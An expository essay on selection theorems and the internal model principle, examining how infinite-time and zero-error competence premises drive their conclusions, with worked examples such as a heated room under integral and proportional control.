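# Infinite-time and finite-time success as premises of selection theorems

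## What does a selection theorem ask of an agent?

A selection theorem is a mathematical result of the form "any system that performs this well must have this structure". The system can be a thermostat, an animal or an AI model, and the structure is usually some model of the system's surroundings. Such results predate the name. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 has the slogan "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the internal model principle, which concerns controllers that keep an error at zero despite disturbances. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) named these results and proposed a research programme on them for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want.

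A modern AI model gets its internal structure from training, which adjusts the model until it scores well, much as natural selection kept the animals that bred. Wentworth asked what structure such processes tend to produce, and framed the question in terms of an agent's "type signature": which parts the agent has (goals, say, or a world model), what goes into and out of each part, and how the parts sit in the underlying brain or program. A selection theorem assumes some of the type signature and derives more of it. The theorem need not mention selection. A theorem about what all optimal agents have in common counts, because a process that favours performance will tend to find such agents. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses the term slightly more narrowly, for conclusions about an agent's internal representations that follow from guarantees about its performance.

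A selection theorem has a competence premise, which sets how well the agent must perform, for how long and on which tasks, and a structural conclusion, which states what such an agent must have. One example in Wentworth's follow-up post, *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021), is the Kelly criterion. A gambler makes a series of independent bets and can stake up to their whole wealth on each. Gamblers who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth at every bet reach the highest long-run growth rate with probability 1, so we should expect to find such gamblers wherever growth determines who remains. But the premise includes "long-run", which here means over infinitely many bets, and real gamblers only place finitely many.

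If an agent falls short of the premise, the theorem does not show whether it has the structure. Applying the theorem to trained agents also requires arguing that training produces agents that meet the premise, and that the setting fits. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in a comment under Wentworth's post, writing that arguments from consistent betting need some further assumption, such as a money-like resource that the agent does not value for its own sake.

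### A small world and a measure of failure

Most of the recent theorems use the same basic setup. At each time step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a next state partly by chance. The transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed and on its goal, if it has one. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stop or a reset, and the horizon $H$ is the number of time steps over which the agent acts and is judged.

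*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) illustrates this with a toy world of five squares in a row. The agent starts on the middle square and can try to move right, which works with probability $p_R$, or left, which works with probability $p_L$. If a move fails, the agent stays where it is. Moving outward from either end square returns it to the middle. The goal is to reach an end and then be in the middle on the next step.

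An agent that always tries right gets to the right-hand end sooner or later, has one try at the jump back, and so succeeds with probability $p_R$. For an agent that always tries left the figure is $p_L$. Say $p_R = 0.8$ and $p_L = 0.6$. The best possible chance of success is then 0.8, and the always-left agent has a chance of 0.6. Its regret, the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible, is

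$$\delta = 1 - \frac{0.6}{0.8} = 0.25.$$

Nayebi defines regret by this same ratio. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) calls it the failure rate, and much of the later work builds on that paper.

Regret compares the agent with the best possible agent, not with certain success. The always-right agent has $\delta = 0$ but still fails one time in five. An agent that succeeds 6 times in 10,000 when the best possible agent would succeed 8 times also has $\delta = 0.25$, which may make it sound more successful than it is. In control theory, by contrast, zero error means that the signal is on target.

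Adding a time limit of $H$ steps to the same task changes the always-left agent's regret, even though the agent and the squares stay the same. With $H = 3$, all three moves must work, so the best possible chance of success drops to $0.8^3 = 0.512$, the always-left agent's chance drops to $0.6^3 = 0.216$, and its regret rises to 0.58. With $H = 10$, its regret is back at about 0.25. Cifuentes and Richens and colleagues set no time limit on goals of this kind, so the agent only has to get there eventually.

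### Four demands inside "well enough"

The most visible part of a competence premise is how long the agent must perform. The shortest possible requirement is a single step, which Richens and colleagues prove is too short to be useful. They construct an agent that is optimal for every goal about the next state, whatever value between 0 and 1 a given transition probability has, so that probability cannot be inferred from the agent's choices. Some premises set a longer, fixed horizon. Others use discounted time, as Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) do in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, where a reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ below 1. The sum formally runs forever, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ all the steps after the first 459 together carry less than 1% of the weight. Still other premises do require infinite time, such as those about the gambler's growth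 rate or an error that must vanish as time goes to infinity.

Goal depth $n$ counts the sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, not the time they take. A goal of depth two may take two steps or two million. Leaving time out can matter a good deal. Cifuentes proves a theorem for agents that see only part of their world, and remarks that moving mostly at random is optimal for the goals in the proof because delay is not penalized. A time penalty might make the theorem false.

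A premise may also require zero error or zero regret, or it may allow a tolerance. Nayebi counts the internal model principle among the results for exactly optimal regulation. Allowing a tolerance usually makes the conclusion less precise. For example, Richens and colleagues allow regret up to $\delta$ and derive a world model (an estimate of the transition probabilities) with an error bound that loosens as $\delta$ grows. The tolerance can also depend on time. In the memory theorem of Yamin and colleagues, the permitted shortfall is multiplied by $\gamma$ for each step that may pass before the decisive choice. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and 459 steps, it is a hundredth of the shortfall permitted at the start.

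Selection theorems also differ in the range of tasks on which they require competence. Uniform competence means regret of at most $\delta$ on every task in a family, while average competence means regret of at most $\delta$ on average over a distribution of tasks. An agent that is perfect on 90 tasks and fails completely on 10 others has an average regret of 0.1 but a worst-case regret of 1. Richens and colleagues state their theorem for uniform competence on all goals up to depth $n$, although their proof uses only $n$ of those goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that an agent with a limited interaction budget cannot be competent everywhere, and they instead certify its knowledge one transition at a time. Nayebi assumes average competence, which is much closer to what a benchmark measures, but the result then depends heavily on the distribution, since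 no theorem can show that an agent distinguishes situations its tasks never test.

The remaining requirement is on the observer, not the agent. Richens and colleagues recover their world model by giving the policy either-or goals and noting which action it picks. Mathematically, the policy is a complete function, so it specifies an action for every goal, including goals nobody has ever set. An evaluator has only a finite record, and no finite record can show what an agent does forever. If the policy is deterministic, the evaluator needs to set each goal only once. Nayebi's estimator also covers policies that randomise, but it needs the probability that the policy picks each branch. An observer who can only watch the choices must repeat a goal about 385 times to estimate one such probability to within 0.05 at 95% confidence.

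Two invented agents show how much these demands differ. Each steers a boat down a straight channel. Every minute the wind pushes the boat one metre to the right and the agent chooses how far to steer. Both boats start two metres to the right of the centre line. The constant agent steers three metres left every minute, wherever the boat is. The correcting agent checks how far the boat is from the line and steers back by that distance.

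After one minute the constant agent is exactly on the line. After two minutes it is two metres to the left, after ten it is eighteen metres to the left, and it never comes back. The correcting agent is one metre to the right of the line at the end of every minute.

So the premise "zero error for one step" covers only the constant agent, "at most one metre off, forever" covers only the correcting agent, and "zero error forever" covers neither. If the boats start five metres out, the constant agent misses in the first minute, so its perfect result held for only one task. An observer who recorded only the first minute from the original start would still have ranked it first. I think the correcting agent is more interesting, because it meets a bound for all time with a rule that doesn't include the wind. To get from one metre to zero, it would have to steer one metre more than it sees, to account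 for the wind.

Real AI agents fall between the cases that are easiest to prove things about. They act in finite episodes, after finite training on finite data, and they sometimes fail. Theorists still have a decent reason to prefer limits. The LessWrong user DragonGod, reviewing *Selection Theorems*, compared such theorems to the analysis of algorithms, where it is far easier to work out what happens as the input grows without end than what happens at one particular size, where every constant counts. But an asymptotic result, one about what happens as some quantity goes to infinity, may give no useful figure at any size that occurs in practice. For example, errors of $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\ln n$ both go to zero, but at $n = 10{,}000$ the first is 0.01 and the second is still 0.11. Bringing $1/\ln n$ down to 0.01 would take an $n$ above $10^{43}$. A bound that holds at each finite $n$, such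 as the one Richens and colleagues prove, is much more useful for assessing a real agent.

### Information in a policy, structure in an agent

The structural conclusion needs as much care as the premise. In the row of squares, if an optimal agent goes right, an observer can infer that $p_R$ is at least as large as $p_L$. If the agent may have regret of up to 0.25 and goes left, the observer can infer only that $p_L$ is at least three quarters of $p_R$. The agent's answers to enough well-chosen either-or questions of this kind narrow down the transition probabilities themselves, and in that sense its policy carries the information.

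It does not follow that some part of the agent represents $p_R$, or that the agent consults such a part when it chooses. An agent that looked up its moves in a table listing the right move for every history and every goal would behave exactly like one that planned ahead with a model, and a procedure that works only from the agent's answers could not tell them apart. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, but they do not claim that the agent uses it to plan. Their result still matters as a claim about learning, because whatever process filled in the table had to get the information from somewhere.

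Most of the theorems describe only an agent's behaviour. The theorems about consistent betting, for instance, establish that an agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility, which Wentworth calls behavioural equivalence. A few results also describe the agent's internal structure, but they assume some of that structure at the outset. In the Gooder Regulator theorem, Wentworth's repair of the 1970 result, one component of the regulator must match the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to the system's states, but the set-up already includes that component and specifies how information passes through it. Yamin and colleagues and Nayebi likewise assume that the policy works through a memory, and then prove which histories the memory must distinguish.

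Wentworth's programme sought a stronger result. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, quotes a target theorem, then unproved, that Thomas Kwa had written up and offered a prize for. Its premise is that a system steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states, and its conclusion is that the system very likely has an internal world model and a search process. "Very likely" meant with a probability that approaches 1 as model size or optimisation power grows, so even the hoped-for theorem was asymptotic. A later post, *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, reverses the problem and asks under which conditions agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, and whether those conditions ever occur naturally.

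## Where does the internal model principle use infinite time and zero error?

The internal model principle is one of the few selection theorems that reach a conclusion about a part of the system, namely that the controller can generate certain signals by itself. The competence premise is correspondingly strong. The error must go to exactly zero as time goes to infinity, for every disturbance of a given kind, even after small changes to whatever is being controlled. Sontag's *Adaptation Implies Internal Model* calls the principle a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own technical assumptions, so the role of time and exactness differs somewhat between versions.

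The classic version covers linear systems, whose equations only add up constant multiples of the variables. Control theorists distinguish the plant (the machine or process under control), the exosystem (the outside process that generates the disturbances or target signals) and the controller. Under error feedback, the controller's only input is the error. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, a companion to their 1976 paper, Francis and Wonham (1975) studied controllers that keep the loop stable and keep regulating when the system's parameters change slightly. They proved that such a controller needs feedback of the regulated quantity and, inside the feedback loop, a model of the exosystem's dynamics.

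### A room with an unknown heat source

The simplest case has one variable:

$$x' = -x + u + d.$$

Here $x$ is how many degrees a room is above its target temperature, $x'$ is its rate of change per hour, $u$ is the heating (or cooling, if negative) that the controller supplies, and $d$ is constant heat from an unmeasured source. The $-x$ term brings the room back to target when nothing else acts on it. With no control, the room ends up $d$ degrees too warm. Cooling in proportion to the error, say $u = -9x$, reduces this to $d/10$ degrees. A higher gain reduces the error further but does not eliminate it.

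Integral control instead keeps adjusting the cooling for as long as there is an error:

$$u' = -\tfrac{1}{4}x.$$

If this loop comes to rest, $u' = 0$ implies $x = 0$, and then $x' = 0$ implies $u = -d$. The controller therefore cancels the heat source exactly, although its rule does not contain $d$. To check that the loop does come to rest, let $v = u + d$, the heat the controller has not yet cancelled. The equations become $x' = -x + v$ and $v' = -x/4$, which do not contain $d$, so whether the error dies out cannot depend on $d$. Together they give $x'' + x' + x/4 = 0$. Every solution has the form $(A + Bt)e^{-t/2}$, which goes to zero.

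If the room starts on target with $u = 0$ and the source then comes on, the error is

$$x(t) = d\,t\,e^{-t/2}.$$

With $d = 1$, the error peaks at 0.74 degrees after two hours, falls to 0.067 after ten and 0.0009 after twenty, and does not return to zero at any finite time. The controller's output is $-\tfrac14$ times the accumulated error, which tends to $4d$, so the output tends to $-d$. After ten hours, the output has reached 96% of that limit.

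Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, describes the same contrast in general terms. Error feedback alone can shrink the final error only with high gain, while feedback with an internal model brings it to exactly zero at moderate gain. However, a controller with an internal model is more complicated and usually needs extra parts to keep the loop stable.

The internal model here is the integrator. With $x = 0$ its equation is $u' = 0$, which generates any constant, as the exosystem $d' = 0$ does. It models the heat source but not the room, and it cancels only constant sources. If the source varies as $\sin t$, the same controller leaves the temperature swinging by 0.8 degrees either side of the target forever, slightly worse than the 0.71 degrees with no control. To cancel that source, the controller must contain an oscillator of the same frequency.

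### From zero error to an internal model

This shows only that an integrator is enough, while the principle is that a controller needs one. To show the need, suppose some linear controller receives only $x$ and brings it to zero for every constant $d$. The argument has five steps.

1. The error vanishes. This step needs the limit. In a stable linear loop the error is the sum of a transient, which dies away, and a steady part, which persists as long as the disturbance does. A constant or a sine wave can tend to zero only if it is zero throughout, so the steady part is exactly zero. The lecture notes *Output Regulation and Internal Model Principle*, from the KTH in Stockholm, put this geometrically: the plant's state approaches a subspace $x = \Pi w$, where $w$ is the state of the exosystem, and on that subspace the error is zero.
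2. The controller then receives no input. This needs exact zero. If an error of 0.01 remained, a controller could multiply it by 100 and get one unit of cooling without any model.
3. The controller must still produce the cancelling signal. With $x$ and $x'$ both zero, the equation of the room leaves only $u = -d$. This needs exact zero too, since a small steady error would leave $u$ merely close to $-d$.
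4. So the controller's free motion, meaning what it does with no input, must generate that signal. This follows from the two steps before it. Because the controller must succeed for every $d$, its free motion must include every constant.
5. Robustness excludes controllers that succeed by coincidence. Suppose the controller measures $d$ directly and sets $u = -d$. It has no integrator, and the error still goes to zero. But if the cooling unit turns out to be 10% stronger than its label says, the room settles $0.1d$ below target. The integral controller passes this test, with $u$ settling at $-d/1.1$ instead.

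The fifth step uses no further limit, but it requires the other four to hold again for each altered plant. In the terms of the recent theorems, it requires uniform competence over a family of plants. *Robust Regulation of MIMO Systems* (Laakkonen, 2017) uses the largest sensible family by requiring a robustly regulating controller to regulate every plant that it stabilises. The room's integral controller stabilises $x' = -ax + bu + d$ for all positive $a$ and $b$, with zero final error in every case. Laakkonen proves that a stabilising controller is robust in this sense if and only if it contains all the non-decaying dynamics of the signal generator, and proves necessity by varying the plant. In an example with a laboratory process of four water tanks, each of the controller's four entries contains the same integrator and oscillator.

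Time does not appear explicitly in Laakkonen's algebra, which requires only that the error be "stable". For the usual linear systems, though, a stable signal is one that decays, and whether a signal decays depends on its long-run behavior. With $t$ in hours, $e^{-0.001t}$ is stable and the constant signal $1$ is not, although they differ by only 1% after ten hours.

The argument depends more on exactly zero error than on infinite time. If the error in a linear loop of this kind is exactly zero for even one second, it is zero for all time, because its curve is a sum of exponentials and polynomials. A loop that starts with an error therefore never has exactly zero error over any stretch of time, and it can reach the zero that the later steps require only in the limit. The argument fails if it stops at a finite time. At ten hours, for example, the integral controller's error is 0.067 degrees,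 but a purely proportional controller with a gain of 14 has the same error and no integrator.

The conclusion, however, applies from the start, because the integrator is already in the controller's equations. Infinite time serves as a test that controllers without an integrator would eventually fail.

### Systems that adapt exactly

Francis and Wonham's theorem takes the division into plant and controller as given. A living cell has no such given division, and few experimenters could perturb one part of it arbitrarily while holding the rest fixed. Sontag therefore proves a version that needs neither the division nor robustness to such perturbations. A system adapts to a class of input signals if, for each signal in the class and each starting state, its state stays bounded and its output goes to zero as time goes to infinity. Under certain conditions, such a system must contain a subsystem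 that has the output as its only input and that can generate every signal in the class while the output is zero.

Without robustness, the theorem needs another condition, because a system whose output is always zero adapts to every input but contains no generator. Sontag requires that a sudden change in the input show up in the output or in one of its derivatives, and adds two technical conditions, which linear systems satisfy automatically.

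For linear systems the proof is a short piece of algebra, and the heated room fits it exactly. The room's response to $d$ under integral control is

$$\frac{s}{s^2 + s + \tfrac14},$$

where $s$ stands for differentiation. The $s$ on top is what removes constants, since the derivative of a constant is zero. Dividing the bottom by the top gives $s + 1$ with a remainder of $\tfrac14$. The remainder over the top, $\tfrac{1}{4s}$, turns out to be a feedback part of the system, and $1/s$ is an integrator. In general, a system that removes a persistent signal must have a factor on top that cancels it, and the same factor reappears underneath in the feedback part, where it generates the signal.

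The nonlinear proof shows more clearly where infinite time is used. Sontag picks a sequence of times $t_1, t_2, \ldots$ going to infinity at which the system's state approaches some point. Because the output tends to zero and depends continuously on the state, the output at that point is exactly zero. If the system starts from such a limit point, its output stays at zero for all time, and the proof obtains the internal model from that motion, though the actual system may never reach such a point. The exosystem also has to keep returning arbitrarily close to its starting state forever, as a constant or a sine wave does. Otherwise, some input signals might have no matching limit point.

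Sontag's example is a model of how the bacterium *E. coli* adapts to a constant concentration of a chemical in its surroundings. The output $y$ is the gap between the steady level of receptor activity and the current one, and the total amount of receptor, $B$, obeys $B' = y$, which makes it an integrator. Sontag remarks that there is no point in applying the theorem here, because the integrator is already visible in the equations. The theorem would be more useful for choosing between rival models of a cell. But an experiment can show only that activity returns close to its old level during the period observed, so anyone who applies the theorem to a real cell has to assume that the return is exact.

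### Starting inside the good states

Wonham's *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (1976) drops differential equations and proves the principle for abstract automata, which step from one state to the next by a fixed rule. A later textbook by Cai and Wonham develops this version, and Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle* explains it in plain language for readers interested in AI agents.

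Let $x$ now be the state of the whole world, controller included, let $\alpha(x)$ be the next state, and let $\gamma(x)$ be the part of $x$ that describes the controller. There is a set $K$ of good states, typically those with zero error, and a subset $A$ of $K$ that the world never leaves once it is inside. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- Feedback: within $K$ the controller runs autonomously. If two states in $K$ have the same controller state, their next controller states are also the same.
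- Detectability: two different states in $A$ lead to different controller states sooner or later.

To prove this, suppose two states in $A$ have the same controller state. By the feedback assumption, their next controller states agree, and since the world never leaves $A$, so do all later ones. By detectability, the two states are then the same. So different states in $A$ have different controller states, and the controller, running by itself, tracks the outside world.

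For example, suppose a street lamp should be on at night and off by day, and each time step is half a day. When the lamp is in the correct state, it switches by itself at the next step. When it is in the wrong state, a light sensor stops it from switching for one step. Day has then become night, or night has become day, so the lamp is in the correct state. After at most one step, the lamp is correct forever, the sensor never intervenes again, and the lamp's own switching copies the alternation of day and night.

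This argument contains no limit, because the theorem assumes what the linear version derived from a limit. In his 2018 note, Wonham assumes that from every starting state the world enters $A$ after some finite number of steps and stays there, and he calls the assumption crucial. The version that Harwood explains requires only that the world stay in $A$ once it is there. A lamp with no sensor that switches every half day also satisfies that version, because it stays right forever if it is set correctly, but it never recovers if it is set wrongly. So the theorem does not explain how a controller reaches the good states, and it does not guarantee a model of the bad ones. That is a serious gap for applying it to agents, since people mostly want an agent to get from a bad situation to a good one.

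A finite deterministic system with $m$ possible states must repeat a state within $m$ steps, so watching the whole system for $m$ steps shows everything it will ever do from that start. A requirement that it succeed forever can therefore be checked in finite time. The lamp and the sky together have only four states, but $m$ grows very quickly with memory, and a controller with 100 bits has more than $10^{30}$ states. The heated room doesn't satisfy the finite-time assumption at all, because its error never reaches zero. The abstract theorem applies only to the motion that the room approaches. Cai and Wonham allow for this in the passage that Harwood quotes, where the tracking error approaches zero "eventually (perhaps as t → ∞)".

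A reader commenting on Harwood's post asked whether the theorem assumes its conclusion. Harwood replied that this sounded about right, and that the real claim is that the assumptions hold for actual controllers that work. The defence of the feedback assumption is that a controller driven by the error receives no input when the error is zero. This is also the second step of the linear argument.

Wonham also derives the feedback assumption from robustness, but the derivation requires robustness to much larger changes than the small perturbations of the linear theorem. Wonham considers changes to the parameters of the exosystem and the plant that leave regulation perfect. In this set-up, the next controller state does not depend on these changes. If the changes are rich enough to move the exosystem and the plant through all their possible states, the next controller state cannot depend on those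 states either. It then depends only on the controller's current state, so the controller is autonomous.

### Beliefs that ignore observations

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, separate the assumptions more carefully and ask what kind of knowledge the resulting model amounts to. They too assume that the world enters the good states after finitely many steps and stays there. They prove that, under this assumption, an autonomous controller models the whole system, including the plant and itself. To get a model of the environment alone, as Wonham does, they must also assume that each environment state corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. They find this assumption strong and hard to motivate in practice.

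They then interpret each controller state as a belief, which is the set of world states possible when the controller is in that state. When the lamp is on, the belief is "night". At each step, the beliefs change exactly as required by Bayesian filtering, the standard method for tracking a hidden state that changes over time. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities.

This is a very limited kind of Bayesian reasoning. The controller's next belief does not depend on any observation, and two different beliefs never overlap. A weather forecaster who raises the chance of rain from 60% to 70% after looking at the sky violates both conditions. In effect, the theorem describes an agent with nothing left to learn, and anything the lamp's sensor contributed came before the theorem applied.

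Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* makes the same division in time explicit. Detectability seems to require that the controller be sensitive to the outside world, while autonomy seems to require that it be cut off from it. The two are compatible because early errors can give the controller information about the exosystem, and later errors converge to zero. In the heated room, however, the first phase never quite ends, and an agent with a short episode may spend the whole episode in that phase.

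### Small errors, and a rock on a beach

Harwood has also criticised the principle as a selection theorem, partly because the error in many real control systems becomes small but never reaches zero, so the controller keeps receiving corrections and is never autonomous. Baltieri and colleagues argue that if there is noise and the good states include some margin for error, the controller has to react to the noise to stay within the margin, so it is not autonomous even inside the good states. Widening the target from a point to a band therefore makes the competence premise easier to meet but can violate the feedback assumption.

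The theorem's premises could be relaxed by treating small errors as zero and near-autonomy as autonomy, but Harwood doubts that this is safe for every system, because in some (perhaps chaotic ones) the rounded-off errors could compound. They do under the rule "double the number and drop the whole part", where a discrepancy of one millionth grows to the size of the whole range in about 20 steps. Errors can also build up without chaos. Suppose a controller cancels a sine wave with an internal oscillator that runs 0.1% too fast, and nothing corrects it. After 10 cycles, about 6% of the disturbance gets through. After 500 cycles, the oscillator and the wave are exactly out of step, and the controller doubles the disturbance. In the heated room, by contrast, feedback shrinks small errors. Whether rounding is harmless depends on the dynamics and on how long the system runs, which the abstract theorem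 doesn't specify.

Thobani instead attacks the conclusion, arguing that the principle's definition of a model is far too permissive. One example is a bicycle with a suspension spring on ground that gradually levels out. The good states are those in which the bicycle is level. The spring's length corresponds one to one with the ground's height, and all the assumptions hold, so the spring counts as an internal model of the terrain. But it matches the ground only because the ground keeps pushing on it, and it could not predict the next bump.

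Requiring that the outside world not affect the controller during perfect regulation would exclude the spring but not Thobani's second example, a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it flings the rock up the beach, out of reach of the sea, and if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. The rock stays where it landed, and it is slightly radioactive, so its decay serves as a clock. Its position and its clock together are enough to work out the height of every later wave. If we group the rock's states by the wave that occurs with them, the groups match the waves one to one and follow each other by a fixed rule, as the principle's definition of a model requires. But the rock regulates nothing and makes no use of the match. Thobani concludes that a genuine model has to make predictions that an agent can use to guide its actions.

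Thobani's argument that a person couldn't use the rock to predict the waves relies on infinite time. The clock never repeats, so a list of which rock states go with high waves would be infinitely long, and nobody could store it. With a horizon of 100 waves, the list has only 200 entries, one for each combination of clock reading and resting place, and anyone who already knew the pattern of the waves could write it down. The knowledge would then be in the list and not in the rock. But the match itself is easier to get over a short time than over an infinite one, because the clock has to distinguish only 100 moments.

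## What must a controller contain if small errors over a limited time are enough?

An allowance of 1% does away with the integrator in the heated room, $x' = -x + u + d$. Proportional control, $u = -Kx$, turns the equation into $x' = -(1+K)x + d$, and the temperature settles at

$$x = \frac{d}{1+K}.$$

With $K = 99$, the steady error is 1% of $d$. If the room is on target when the heat source comes on, the error climbs to this value within a few minutes and never exceeds it. Under the integral controller $u' = -x/4$, the error reaches 74% of $d$ and takes about 14.5 hours to fall below 1% of $d$. A ten-hour test with a tolerance of 1% of $d$ would therefore pass the controller without an internal model and fail the integral controller, which has one.

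The argument that an internal model is necessary fails at its second step, because the controller still receives an input, the remaining error of $d/100$, whose size determines $d$. In effect the room measures the source, since it warms up until the controller's response nearly balances the source. The controller has no memory and does nothing when its input is zero.

### The gain that a tolerance requires

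For a disturbance that varies as a sine wave, what matters is the loop gain $L$, the factor by which a signal of that frequency changes on one trip round the loop, through the controller and the room. ($L$ is a complex number, so it covers changes in timing as well as in size.) Let $y$ be the error with no control and $e$ the error with it. Feedback subtracts $Le$ from what the error would otherwise have been, so $e = y - Le$, or

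$$e = \frac{y}{1+L}.$$

To reduce the error to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its uncontrolled size, the loop needs $|1+L| \ge 1/\varepsilon$. Since $|1+L|$ is at most $1+|L|$, this implies

$$|L| \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1.$$

Reducing the error to 10% of its uncontrolled size requires a loop gain of at least 9, and reducing it to 1% requires at least 99. The required gain is infinite only when $\varepsilon = 0$. The room's own response to a sine wave is finite, so the infinite gain has to come from the controller. A linear controller has infinite gain at a frequency only if it contains an undamped oscillator of that frequency (for a constant disturbance, an integrator), and this oscillator is the internal model. For any larger $\varepsilon$, the bound sets a minimum loop gain but doesn't require the controller to have a particular structure.

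Very different controllers can meet the same bound. The leaky integrator

$$u' = -\tfrac{1}{396}u - \tfrac14 x$$

comes to rest at $u = -99x$, so it too leaves 1% of a constant disturbance. But it gets its gain by accumulating small responses over hundreds of hours, while the proportional controller reacts strongly and at once.

### Is high gain a model of anything?

If the thermometer is disconnected, the proportional controller's output drops to zero immediately, while the leaky integrator keeps cooling and its output falls by only 0.25% in the first hour. Because the integrator produces a nearly constant output without any input, it seems fair to call it an approximate model of the heat source.

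It is hard to say the same of the proportional controller. With $K = 99$, it reduces every disturbance slower than 10 radians per hour by at least a factor of ten, whether constant, periodic or irregular. Its design shows at most that somebody expected slow disturbances. The sign of $K$ also encodes the fact that cooling lowers the room's temperature, but none of this would help anyone predict $d$.

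How much a controller must generate for itself depends on how strongly it amplifies errors. Take $d = 1$ and suppose that $x$ and $x'$ both stay within $\varepsilon$ of zero. The room's equation gives $u = -d + x + x'$, so $u$ stays within $2\varepsilon$ of $-1$. Now split the output of a linear controller into its response to the errors of the past $\tau$ hours and what it would be producing anyway, from the state it was in $\tau$ hours ago. Let $G$ be the largest output that errors no bigger than 1 can build up in $\tau$ hours. The response to recent errors is then at most $G\varepsilon$, and the controller's earlier state must supply at least

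$$1 - (G+2)\varepsilon.$$

For the integral controller over ten hours, $G$ is 2.5, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ at least 95.5% of the cancelling signal comes from inside. For the proportional controller, $G$ is 99 and the bound is negative, so none of the signal has to come from inside. A small error therefore requires an approximate generator, provided that the controller's gain is well below $1/\varepsilon$ and that it succeeds for every $d$, not just one. This version of the principle needs neither infinite time nor zero error, but it adds a premise about gain.

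In *An approximate internal model principle*, Andrews, Sontag and Iglesias (2008) prove a similar result for nonlinear systems. They consider a family of systems that depend on a small number $\varepsilon$, where each system's output and its first few derivatives eventually stay within a constant multiple of $\varepsilon$. If the systems also respond detectably to their inputs, each contains a subsystem that can generate the input to within a constant multiple of $\varepsilon$ while the output is small.

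The proof assumes that the equations vary smoothly with $\varepsilon$ down to $\varepsilon = 0$, which prevents a tiny error from having a large effect. Proportional control with $K = 1/\varepsilon - 1$ violates this assumption, because the room's equation becomes $x' = -x/\varepsilon + d$, which has no limit at $\varepsilon = 0$. The theorem and the counterexample are compatible because the theorem describes systems near a perfectly adapting one, and high gain is another way to get small errors.

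Andrews and colleagues' result removes the need to assume that a living cell adapts exactly. In their model of *E. coli*, exact adaptation requires an enzyme to act at the same rate on active receptors with and without the chemical attached. If the rates differ by $\varepsilon$, the cell's adaptation and its integrator both become approximate. However, they still define adaptation by what happens as time goes to infinity.

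### What a time limit changes

A time limit relaxes the accuracy that a model needs. Suppose a controller without feedback cancels the disturbance $\sin \omega t$ by playing back $\sin((\omega + \Delta)t)$. The two waves start in step and drift apart, and at time $t$ the part that gets through is at most

$$2\left|\sin\frac{\Delta t}{2}\right| \le |\Delta|\,t.$$

The error in temperature obeys the same bound, because the room only smooths whatever gets through. To keep the error within $\varepsilon$ up to time $T$, it is enough that

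$$|\Delta| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{T}.$$

With $\omega$ at 1 radian per hour, an accuracy of 1% for ten hours allows a frequency error of 0.1%, and the same accuracy for a hundred hours allows 0.01%. The allowed frequency error is zero only if $T$ is infinite or $\varepsilon$ is zero.

If such a controller succeeds for a time $T$, we can infer its internal frequency only to within roughly $\varepsilon/T$. If the run is short enough, we cannot even be sure what kind of model the controller contains. For example, a disturbance with a period of 260 days changes by at most 1% of its amplitude in ten hours, so a controller that treats it as a constant does as well as one that contains the right oscillator.

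Feedback makes the calibration less demanding. Put the oscillator inside the loop, so that the temperature error keeps correcting it:

$$u = -v, \qquad v'' + \omega_0^2 v = k x'.$$

For a disturbance whose frequency differs from $\omega_0$ by a small $\Delta$, this controller has a gain of about $k/(2|\Delta|)$. With $k = 1$ and $\omega_0$ at 1 radian per hour, the bound on loop gain allows a frequency error of about 0.35% for a steady error of 1%, which never grows. The allowed frequency error now depends on how long the loop takes to correct itself, not on the horizon $T$. Here the slowest part of the initial error halves about every 3.2 hours.

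If the disturbance and the length of the run are known in advance, the controller can play back a stored recording and does not need a generator. To cancel that same sine wave to within 1% for 100 hours, a recording that holds each value for 0.02 hours needs 5,000 values and must start within about half a minute of the right moment. An oscillator needs only a frequency, an amplitude and a phase. Doubling the run doubles the length of the recording but does not change the oscillator. The recording also contains only one signal, while the oscillator can produce sine waves of any amplitude and phase, depending on its starting state.

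The line between a recording and a generator is not sharp, though, because a recording that loops generates a periodic signal forever. Engineers use this in repetitive control, where a delay line feeds its output back into its own input. Astolfi, Praly and Marconi (2021), in *Nonlinear Robust Periodic Output Regulation of Minimum Phase Systems*, note that such a delay can generate any signal of the right period and is equivalent to infinitely many oscillators. Niu, Astolfi and Scarciotti (2025), in *Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Non-periodic Non-smooth Exogenous Signals*, describe the outside signal as an explicit function of time, without a differential equation, so a square wave, for instance, can enter their equations directly. But they still want the error to vanish as time goes to infinity, and with error feedback their controller still needs an internal model, which may vary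 with time.

### Approximate and practical regulation

Control theorists have studied weaker goals than zero error for decades. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2021), in *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, distinguish three of them by the eventual size of the error. Approximate regulation means

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} |e(t)| \le \varepsilon,$$

so the error ends up no larger than $\varepsilon$, apart from an excess that dies away. Asymptotic regulation is the case $\varepsilon = 0$. Practical regulation means that the designer can make $\varepsilon$ as small as desired, though never zero, by tuning the controller. The proportional controller achieves practical regulation of the room, with $K$ as the tuning knob.

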